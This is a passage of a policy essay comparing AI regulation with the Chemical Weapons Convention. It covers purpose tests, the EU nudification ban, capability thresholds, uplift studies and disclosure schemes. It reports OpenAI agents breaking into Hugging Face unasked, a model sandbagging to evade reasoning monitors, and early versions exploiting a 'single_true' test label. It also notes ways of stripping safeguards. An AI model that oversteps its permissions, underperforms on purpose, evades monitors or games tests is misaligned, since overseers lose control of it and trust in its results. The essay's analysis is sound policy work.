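A testing laboratory might run the model with its refusals switched off to find out the most it could do for an attacker. Testing is a permitted purpose, and switching off refusals is consistent with it, because testers learn little about a model's skill if it refuses every task. But the laboratory must then isolate the model as a different safeguard. If it ran the model on a machine with an open internet connection, it would fail condition (b) even though nobody there meant any harm.

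A hospital's security staff use the model to look for weaknesses in the hospital's own network. They may also need a working exploit to convince a manufacturer that the flaw in its scanner is serious. A monitored account for a few vetted employees fits this purpose, but a full copy of the weights on a shared drive that any contractor can open is more than the staff need, much as a tonne of sarin is more than medical researchers need.

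An extortion group wants to lock the hospital's records and demand money. It fails condition (a) as soon as it holds the model for that purpose, before it attacks anyone. Even a version with every safeguard would be unlawful for the group to hold, just as a spoonful of pesticide is unlawful for somebody who buys it to poison a neighbour. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, so the rule would mainly add a ban on preparing to do it. The police would rarely learn of the preparation in time.

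A ban on purposes is hardest to apply to the public download site. Its operator may sincerely want to help small hospitals that cannot get an account with a big developer, and defence is a permitted purpose. But the extortion group can download the model too, and anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

Whether open access fits the purpose has to depend on how dangerous the model is compared with what attackers already have. If the model is no better at finding flaws than existing free tools, the site should pass. If it can take over a well-defended company network, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's tests, the site should probably fail, because people who download the model may be able to remove its safeguards. That answer could change once defenders have used the model to fix most of the flaws it can find. Open models are only months behind the leading closed ones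 in hacking, so governments may soon have to make this judgement about a real model.

### What could replace quantity?

If an inspector finds 50 kilograms of nerve agent, the quantity is good evidence of what it is for. An AI model is a file and has no comparable quantity, so an inspector would need some other observable sign of its holder's intent.

The list of people with access is an obvious place to look for evidence of a model's purpose. Giving strangers a link to the model does not fit a claim that it is for defending one hospital. But narrow access proves little, because an extortion group also limits its tools to a few trusted members. A gang could also pose as a security company, or log in with a nurse's stolen password so that the records show the hospital as the user.

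Removing safeguards is probably more incriminating when a customer has no professional reason to do it. But AISI switched them off to test models, and Anthropic lifted them for the trusted partners who received Claude Mythos 5. An attacker may also be able to leave the safeguards on and split a job into requests that each look innocent.

The data used to tune a model, meaning to train it further for a particular job, can reveal a lot about its intended purpose. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The dataset has no obvious civilian use. It resembles an empty shell designed to release gas, which the Convention counts as a weapon on its own. Hacking data is more ambiguous, because records of old flaws can be used to train a model to repair software or to attack it. A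 model that is already good at hacking may need no tuning, and a holder who did tune it can delete the data.

American policy has relied most on measures of computing power. A 2023 order by President Biden singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department built a worldwide licensing scheme around similar measures, but within four months it announced that it would withdraw it. Gupta and Reddie argue that such limits are easy to bargain away because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. They also show that small systems can be dangerous. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on chips roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip.

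The number of calculations used to train a model measures how much work went into making it. The computing power used to run the model is a closer match for the quantity of a chemical, because it limits how much the holder can do. For example, a hospital with a thousand computers has no obvious need for enough computing power to scan a million of them.

Unfortunately, a single attack requires very little use of a model. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest network at a median cost of $168. At that price, the $100 million in credits that Anthropic gave to defenders would pay for nearly 600,000 attempts. Heavy use may therefore be a better sign of a defender than of a criminal, whereas a large quantity of a nerve agent suggests that someone intends to use it as a weapon.

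Using AI can leave evidence of purpose that chemistry usually lacks. A chemist can make a poison without writing down why, but someone who uses an AI agent has to tell it what to do, often in plain words. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep those instructions. A request to lock a hospital's files and draft a ransom note would make the purpose clear. But attackers can falsely claim that the hospital hired them to test its defences, and if they run the model on their own machines, the developer has no record to check.

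### Copies and strangers

The Convention requires states to destroy their chemical weapons, and inspectors can watch them do it. Inspectors cannot confirm the destruction of an AI model in the same way, because other copies may remain after one is deleted. *Double-edged tech*, a briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes more generally that models and data are effortless to share, while computing hardware is easier to trace.

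An extortion group that used a stolen model would break the purpose test, just as it would if it used a stolen chemical. Defenders of the test can also argue that the Convention works even though recipes for poison can be copied freely. But a recipe is harder to use than a model. Someone with the formula for VX still has to obtain the ingredients and make it safely, while someone with the weights of a hacking model only has to rent a computer to run it.

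The test therefore has to apply before the first release. Export controls, by contrast, tend to exempt software that is already public. According to CFG, the EU's export rules and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on trade in sensitive goods, cover software for developing weapons but exclude software that is generally available to the public. A developer might need a licence to send a program to one foreign buyer but not to publish it for everybody. The exemption makes some sense for trade controls, because officials can do little about a program that is already widely available, but for a dangerous AI model it would reward publishing to everybody, which is the riskiest choice.

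A ban on purposes should look at what each holder uses a model for, because the model itself has no single purpose. The same weights can serve a hospital and an extortion group at the same time. A chlorine plant also serves many customers, and one customer's crime does not turn all of the plant's chlorine into a weapon. A developer that runs its own service can treat each account separately, as Anthropic did when it gave its less restricted model only to vetted partners. But it still has to tell customers apart when their requests are identical, since both the hospital and the extortion group want to know how someone could break into the hospital.

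The operator of a download site cannot judge users' purposes, because it does not know who will use the model or why. If the law covered only the operator's own purpose, nearly every release would be legal. The law could instead hold the operator responsible for misuse that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in some sense, so this rule would need limits. It might apply only when the misuse is easy to repeat and the operator has failed to take reasonable precautions.

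This shifts partly from banning purposes to punishing carelessness. But condition (b) of the original test already does something similar, since good intentions do not excuse an unsuitable quantity.

### Harm that nobody intended

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of OpenAI's models, although nobody had asked them to. Testing models is a permitted purpose, so OpenAI would have met condition (a). The agents were not people or states, so a rule about human purposes would not apply to the agents' purposes.

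The case might still breach condition (b), because a test of hacking ability needs isolation that can contain the model, and OpenAI's failed to contain it. A strict version of the rule would make every escape a breach. That seems too harsh, because a state can weigh its sarin in advance, while a laboratory may learn that its isolation was inadequate only when a model escapes. It would be fairer to judge the laboratory by what a careful tester would have done with the knowledge available at the time.

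Even then, the purpose test would not cover some accidents. Suppose the hospital follows every rule, but its agent shuts down a ventilator while looking for flaws. The hospital would still pass the test because it had a good purpose and suitable safeguards. The Convention has the same gap, since a gas leak at a well-run factory is not chemical warfare. Other laws deal with factory safety and compensation, and AI would need its own equivalents.

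### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The European Union already bans some uses of AI. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act prohibits certain systems for manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance, but none of its bans is about hacking or weapons. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the bans have applied since February 2025 and require officials to assess each case individually.

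The EU AI Act often relies on a system's "intended purpose", which it defines as the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions and sales material (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A "provider" is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into use. The definition of intended purpose suits honest providers because it tells a regulator which use to check, but it is much less suited to catching dishonest ones, who can state any purpose they like.

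A newer ban tries to deal with this. It covers nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The European Commission did not propose the ban in its November 2025 plan to amend the Act. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament each proposed one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December.

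The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law, shows that the rules differ for providers and users. A provider may not put a system on the market or into service if:

- producing such material is its intended purpose; or
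- the system makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes, and lacks adequate safeguards.

A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

This is close to the AI purpose test above. The provider cannot avoid the ban by giving the system an innocent label, because foreseeable results also count. Whether use is lawful depends on the user's own purpose, so the same system can be lawful for one person to use and unlawful for another.

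The lawmakers explained their choices in the recitals, or introductory notes, of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images, so it has no counterpart to the Convention's ban on development. It does not cover a user who produces a forbidden image by accident. Suitable safeguards could include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

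The recitals are less clear about models that anyone can download. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. This limit is realistic, because a developer cannot repair copies on other people's computers, but it could also let a developer reduce its later duties by giving up control. A regulator could respond by demanding stronger safeguards before an open release, since the provider has to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. But the law counts only attempts that need no significant technical modification, and it is unclear whether retraining a downloaded model to stop refusing requests would be significant.

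In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) asked in *Targeted and Ignored* for the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in sexual deepfakes or were associated with them online.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in at least two EU countries on the ban's first day. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that these sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one of the ten that seemed to be gone was subject to Estonian law.

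The auditors uploaded a computer-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten sites. Eight removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without asking for payment. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) says the sites' only protection was a box in which users confirmed that they had consent. The recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, which a ticked box does not provide. The audit also shows what happens when a supplier accepts a customer's stated purpose without checking it.

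The law has applied for only one day, which is too short a time to judge it. It carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says officials have already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. The Commission's guidelines are still in draft, and the public can comment until 8 January 2027.

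A ban on fake nude pictures of real people, even if well enforced, would be an easier case than a ban on hacking. Apart from rare medical exceptions, almost nobody has a good reason to make such a picture without the person's consent. A provider can therefore block the whole category and lose very little, much as governments can ban nearly all nerve agent production. Finding software flaws is more like handling chlorine, because both have enormous legitimate demand. The hospital's staff and the gang could write the same exploit code, so a filter that blocks it stops both.

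The ban also lets companies export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home, as EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). The Convention, by contrast, forbids members to transfer a chemical weapon to anyone. EDRi also calls the new bans rushed and says lawmakers should have used the Act's regular review of its prohibitions.

### Research outside the law

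People usually discover unplanned capabilities during research and testing, and the AI Act exempts much of that work. Article 2(6) (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before its provider puts it on the market or into service.

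Researchers disagree about how far these exemptions reach. A position paper, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), argues that the Act could apply to scientists in many more cases than they realise. According to the introductory note that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, other AI systems remain under the Act even when people use them for research, so a commercial chatbot does not become exempt when a chemist asks it for help.

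Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reads the word "sole" in the scientific exemption as excluding models that also serve commercial ends. The Act does not define scientific research, but it seems to treat research aimed at a product differently from other research. Pistillo borrows a possible dividing line from REACH, the EU's main law on chemical safety. REACH has easier rules for scientific work on less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, with laboratory measures to limit people's exposure. It has separate rules for developing products, which may involve a pilot plant or a full-scale factory.

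On this analogy, training a small model to deceive so that scientists can study deception would count as scientific research, but work to make a company's models more capable would not. Pistillo admits the analogy is imperfect. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at CERN's particle collider, and a finding about how models work may later help a company build a better one.

A frontier developer working on its next product would probably fail the scientific exemption but could still rely on Article 2(8). In the case of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic allowed wide use inside the company from 24 February 2026. Pistillo argues that a company's own use of a system can count as putting it into service, though the question remains open. If that is right, and some of the use took place in the EU, the Article 2(8) exemption would have ended around that date. It would still have covered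 the earlier training and testing, when the first signs of the danger appeared. Separate EU rules on systemic risk can apply earlier to the most capable general-purpose models.

The scientific exemption also covers an exempt system's "output." If a model built purely for science found a flaw in a bank's cipher, the Act would not cover the flaw either. The purpose test for AI would not help much here, because it governs systems, and a system's access controls and safeguards don't restrict a description of the flaw once somebody has read it.

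The Convention handles research better than the AI Act does, because it permits research without exempting it from condition (b). An AI rule could do the same by requiring something like REACH's controlled conditions. A university could then study a hacking model on an isolated computer, but it would break the rule if it emailed the weights to a dozen collaborators without checking how they would store them, even if all of them were doing honest research.

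## What would a list of dangerous AI capabilities contain?

A ban on hostile uses of AI would need a list like the Convention's schedules, because a developer whose model turns out to be good at hacking has to know whether it must tell anyone. AI companies have already written such lists for themselves. The lists name dangerous capabilities and set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the developer must add safeguards.

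### The companies' lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, each with a High and a Critical threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds. Slightly simplified, they look like this:

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: helps a novice make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological one without human help | Helps people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. Separately, replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new one |
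| Hacking | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | None |
| AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates the research | Replaces all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
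| Sabotage by the AI itself | None | Has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception to make catastrophic sabotage plausible |

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its "High" capability level in weapons or hacking. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

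OpenAI reached that point before it was ready. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The company had released its first model with a High rating for hacking only in February.

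Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, which is why its policy did not require it to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. Its threshold for sabotage is unusual because it depends partly on how people use a model. A company could cross it by giving a model access to more sensitive systems, without making the model any more capable.

For AI research, the two companies measure different things. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had placed Astra below even the High threshold in that area. These statements don't show which company was further ahead.

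### What gets onto a company's list

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to harm that is plausible, measurable and severe, that was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The Convention's negotiators also considered how much industry needed each chemical, but none of OpenAI's five criteria concerns usefulness. Leaving it out makes sense for a company that intends to sell the model with safeguards. A government deciding whether to restrict a capability would have to consider how useful that capability is.

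The requirement that a harm be measurable is more troubling. If nobody knows how to test for a danger, it stays off the main list however bad it might be. OpenAI puts some of these dangers on a second list for further research, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Nuclear and radiological weapons are also on the second list, partly because much of the necessary information is classified.

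Both companies also leave themselves room to do less if their competitors do less. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its rivals or has strong evidence that they all have good protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do this only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

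Anthropic may well be right that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. But a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has to give up chemical weapons even if its neighbour keeps them, and a list of dangerous AI capabilities is much weaker if it requires less of developers when a rival breaks the rules.

### Computing power and named risks in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold.

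The closest thing in the Convention to a test based on computing power is the rule that lets inspectors visit plants because of what they might be able to make. Computing power is quite a good measure for deciding what to look at more closely, but it is a bad definition of danger. Gupta and Reddie point to Ukraine's small military models and to Chinese companies that trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export limits.

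The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they are following the Act, does name dangers. Its chapter on safety lists four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
- hacking;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their own model might pose. This is the most useful duty in any of these documents for unplanned capabilities, because a company that tests only for listed dangers will miss the rest, as chemists long missed the toxicity of TEPP.

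The lists depend a lot on who writes them. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. In the Convention, precursors are ingredients, and companies may make and sell most of the listed ones as long as they declare large amounts. A list that bans systems has to be much more precise than one that only triggers a report, since including a trait that ordinary models already have would make existing products illegal.

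### Sorting five capabilities

The Convention's schedules weigh danger against civilian use. Here is roughly where five AI capabilities would fall on the same criteria:

| Capability | Who needs it for lawful work | What misuse could do | Closest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Almost everyone who writes or runs software | Break-ins on a huge scale | 3 |
| Planning the synthesis of toxic chemicals | Drug and pesticide companies, defence laboratories | Easier routes to poisons, including new ones | 2 |
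| Designing pathogens | Vaccine and gene therapy researchers, for many of the same skills | A pandemic | 2, or 1 for making human viruses more dangerous |
| Breaking ciphers | Cryptographers and intelligence agencies | Exposure of bank, medical and state secrets | 2 |
| Automating AI research | Every AI developer | Faster arrival of all the other dangers | 3 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Finding software flaws goes on Schedule 3, like phosgene, because so many people need it for lawful work. Breaking ciphers also has a lawful use, since cryptographers test a cipher by trying to break it, but few other people need to do it. One could also split the first row and put writing a complete attack on Schedule 2, since fewer people need the attack than need to know about the flaw.

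Automated AI research goes on the lightest schedule because demand for it is so high, even though both companies fear that it could bring on other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. The schedules reflect how suspicious a capability is more than how harmful it could be. Automated AI research needs a separate rule because the main worry about it does not depend on anyone having a hostile purpose.

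Only part of one row reaches Schedule 1. Chemists can make plastics without producing sarin, but AI models gain useful and dangerous skills together. OpenAI's tests for Critical ability in biology show this overlap. In one, a model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. In another, it predicts how small changes affect a human protein. A model that improves at either becomes more useful to medicine, and OpenAI treats the same improvement as a warning sign.

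The strictest tier would work better if it listed outputs. Hardly anyone needs a production route for VX or a design for a more contagious human virus, so developers could block such answers with little inconvenience to their customers. Vetted defence and vaccine laboratories could have a narrow exemption, as small research laboratories do under Schedule 1. A filter would still have to detect a forbidden answer when a user asks for it in harmless-looking pieces.

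### How would anyone measure a capability?

Inspectors can weigh a chemical, but AI capabilities have no natural unit of measurement. A threshold for a capability therefore needs a test and a pass mark, and choosing each takes a good deal of judgement.

OpenAI ran four tests to see whether Astra could help a novice with known biological threats. It set the pass mark for three of them at about the 80th percentile of human experts. For the fourth, which tested hands-on weapons knowledge, it used the experts' most common answers. Astra refused to answer some questions, so OpenAI also calculated a second score that counts refusals as successes.

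| Test | Pass mark | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge for making biological weapons | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the third test, Astra fails if a refusal counts as ignorance and passes if it counts as knowledge. Presumably Astra knew some of the answers it refused to give. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as knowledge and rated Astra High overall.

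Astra scored below the thresholds for Critical ability in biology. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for the three newest biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admitted that the thresholds were difficult to choose.

The company tests models' chemical capabilities much less than their biological ones because biological weapons could kill more people. It uses the biological results for the whole category, including chemical weapons. This approach could miss a model that is unusually capable with nerve agents but only average with viruses. MegaSyn, which found VX in a search for toxic molecules, was specialized in this way.

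### Testing people with and without the model

To test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, researchers can run an uplift study, which compares what people can do with the model and without it. This is more direct than a quiz, because a good quiz score does not show that the model would help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest uplift studies so far, run by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

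The researchers first defined who counted as a non-expert. For the chemical part, participants had to have passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a degree in it. Over 7,000 people were invited and 527 took part, each writing a plan for an imaginary attack. Most played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000.

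There were three groups in each field:

- Group A planned with an ordinary search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the AI model on the second.
- Group B used only the search engine.
- Group C used the model from the start.

Comparing C's plans with the first-day plans of A and B shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch. Comparing A's plans from the two days shows whether it helps them improve an existing plan. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

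The researchers confirmed "material uplift" only if the same measure improved in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. They also asked experts whether the model taught as well as someone with a relevant PhD.

| Type of weapon | Plans with expert-level teaching from the model | Material uplift confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
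| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical result is a good argument against thresholds based on expert-level answers. The model often taught chemistry very well, but plans written with its help were not materially better than those written with a search engine. A list triggered by expert-level teaching would have covered all four fields, though the researchers confirmed uplift in only one.

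The radiological result is a bigger problem for the companies' lists, because this study confirmed uplift only in that field. OpenAI does not track radiological weapons in its main list, and Anthropic's thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. The EU's Code of Practice does include radiological weapons.

The study was somewhat lenient toward the model. Chemical plans showed some operational improvement when people revised them with the model, but not enough to meet the full standard. With about 45 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. Gupta and colleagues mention a smaller RAND study, with 15 teams and models from 2023, that found no significant difference for biological attacks. A result like that is weak evidence of safety. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

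A regulator would have to decide where to put the burden of proof. The Amazon study required strong evidence before it confirmed a danger, while OpenAI added safeguards to Astra as soon as it could not rule out a danger. For a list that triggers only a report and some extra security, OpenAI's approach seems better, because a false alarm would do little harm. A ban or a long halt to development should require stronger evidence.

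After the study, the developers trained the model on examples of the radiological misuse and updated its content filters. In a retest, the protected model no longer exceeded the criteria, but this does not show that the underlying knowledge is gone. A list would have to specify whether it covers the model as sold or the version without safeguards that a thief might get.

### Scores below the real ability

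A chemical is just as toxic if it is tested badly, but a badly tested AI model can score far below its real ability. Testers call this under-elicitation, and it can happen when they give the model too little time, leave out useful tools or ask in the wrong way. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its record of policy changes that some of its early tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

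For this reason, OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound. It tries to imitate a determined attacker by using the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If it planned to release the weights, it would also retrain the model for the harmful task before testing it. An official list should require equally rigorous testing, or a developer could stay under a threshold by testing less thoroughly.

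Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could sandbag without being caught when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding a testing method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities, but neither helps much if nobody notices the sandbagging.

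Scores can also be too high. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI has now retired, a model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. Testers did not tell it that only one of the five candidates was right, but some early versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". A company that wants to avoid reaching a threshold has good reason to look for errors that inflate scores, and less reason to look for errors that hide ability.

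### How quickly would the list go out of date?

Sarin is as poisonous today as it was in 1938, so a chemical schedule goes out of date mainly when somebody invents a new poison. A list of AI capabilities would also have to account for old abilities becoming cheap. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 attack on AISI's hardest network would cost about $13 a year later and $1 the year after that.

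At those prices, a threshold that covers two or three companies when a government writes it could soon cover hundreds of developers, some of them students. Duties such as round-the-clock monitoring would make little sense for most of them. Officials would then have to either drop the capability from the list, even though it would be just as dangerous, or enforce a rule against people they cannot find. Governments would do better to use the early period, when only a few companies have the capability, to give defenders time to prepare.

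A fixed limit on training computation has the opposite problem, because dangerous models may fall below it as developers learn to train them with less computation. Epoch AI's figure is for the cost of using models, not training them, so it does not show how soon this could happen with the EU's limit.

The companies have tried to slow this ageing by using fixed baselines. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help with new weapons against a world with only the AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each developer could argue that its model adds little to last year's, and the danger could grow a great deal without any model crossing a threshold. But almost every model will eventually look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021.

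Tests become outdated even faster than thresholds. Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing test of writing exploits, and OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included the answers. The company built a replacement from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four biology tests for novices as well, because they may have become too easy to be informative.

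Companies can at least update their lists quickly. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy and twice reworded its AI research threshold, which it conceded "has proven difficult to operationalize". By contrast, the Convention's members took about 20 months to list the Novichoks after receiving a proposal to do so.

But a company can remove a capability from its list as easily as it can add one. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model reaching the company's original threshold for surviving and copying itself should prompt more tests and preparation instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. That may have been a sensible correction, but Anthropic needs only its board's approval for such a change, after consulting a trust that oversees the company. When governments change the chemical schedules, any member state can object and force a vote.

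### What biology learned from lists

American rules for risky biology have moved from listing named agents towards listing effects. A 2012 policy on federally funded research required extra review for experiments that both involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and could have one of seven effects, such as making a vaccine useless. The 2001 mousepox experiment had that effect, but the policy would not have covered it because mousepox was not one of the 15.

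A 2024 policy covered many more agents. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to replace that policy, and defined dangerous research by its results. The order covers research on infectious agents or toxins if the research could have serious consequences for society and "seeks or achieves" one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or infect new species. Because of the word "achieves", the order also covers researchers who produce one of these outcomes by accident.

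Rules about effects are harder to follow than lists. A technician can check a name against a list in a minute, but predicting whether a change will make a virus more contagious takes expertise, and experts may disagree. Laboratories therefore still need lists for everyday work, as chemical plants do.

Drawing on this experience, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) that developers should test biological models before release, concentrating on abilities that could lead to very large harms, especially pandemics. This would keep the list short. A laboratory that had to report every model with some conceivable misuse would send in more reports than anyone could read.

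A list of named models would not work for AI, because a new model can replace a dangerous one within weeks. The law should instead describe what a person could do with a model, such as take over a well-defended network without expert help. It could leave the tests and pass marks to a technical body that can change them in days. Like the American order on biology, it should cover abilities that a developer achieves as well as those it seeks.

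## What should a laboratory have to do when it finds a dangerous capability by accident?

A developer usually learns before anyone else that its model has crossed a capability threshold, and a list of dangerous capabilities achieves little if the developer can keep that result to itself. The Convention offers no precedent for requiring disclosure, because it contains no general duty to report a new poison. People who find a flaw in software often tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair before they publish, and this practice, called coordinated disclosure, is a better precedent. In June 2024, a group of AI policy researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed extending it to dangerous AI capabilities.

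### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

The researchers designed their scheme for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. It works like this:

1. Somebody finds evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. The finder could be the developer, an evaluator under contract, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally a new office in the US government. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to report, while other finders could report voluntarily and would also tell the developer.
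3. The coordinator works out what kind of danger it is and passes serious reports to the agency responsible for that field.
4. That agency leads a working group of officials, companies and outside experts, which checks the report and prepares defences. A threat that could kill hundreds of people goes to the president and the National Security Council.
5. Meanwhile the developer restricts access to the model, guards it against theft and helps the defenders use it. The public learns about the capability later.

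A dangerous capability is enough to require a report, even if it has harmed nobody. The researchers borrowed their definition from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automating attacks on many kinds of computer, or evading human control. Many of the experts found definitions like this too vague, and the researchers agreed. They feared that some companies would report everything to avoid blame, while others would stay silent because they weren't sure the law would protect them.

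The office would be cheap. The researchers estimated that it would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. Anthropic gave the partners who tested Claude Mythos Preview free usage worth more than ten times that budget.

To illustrate the scheme, the researchers imagined a company that discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. Federal agencies confirm the result and use the model to find and repair weak points. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, except that Anthropic itself chose which defenders to help.

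The researchers acknowledged that the scheme works only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Open models are so close behind the leading closed ones in hacking that defenders may have a head start of only a few months.

### What the law requires now

Biden's order had already required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator, so the federal government relies mostly on cooperation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has also referred to commitments the companies made in a "White House Accord".

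Firmer duties have come from two American states and the European Union:

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
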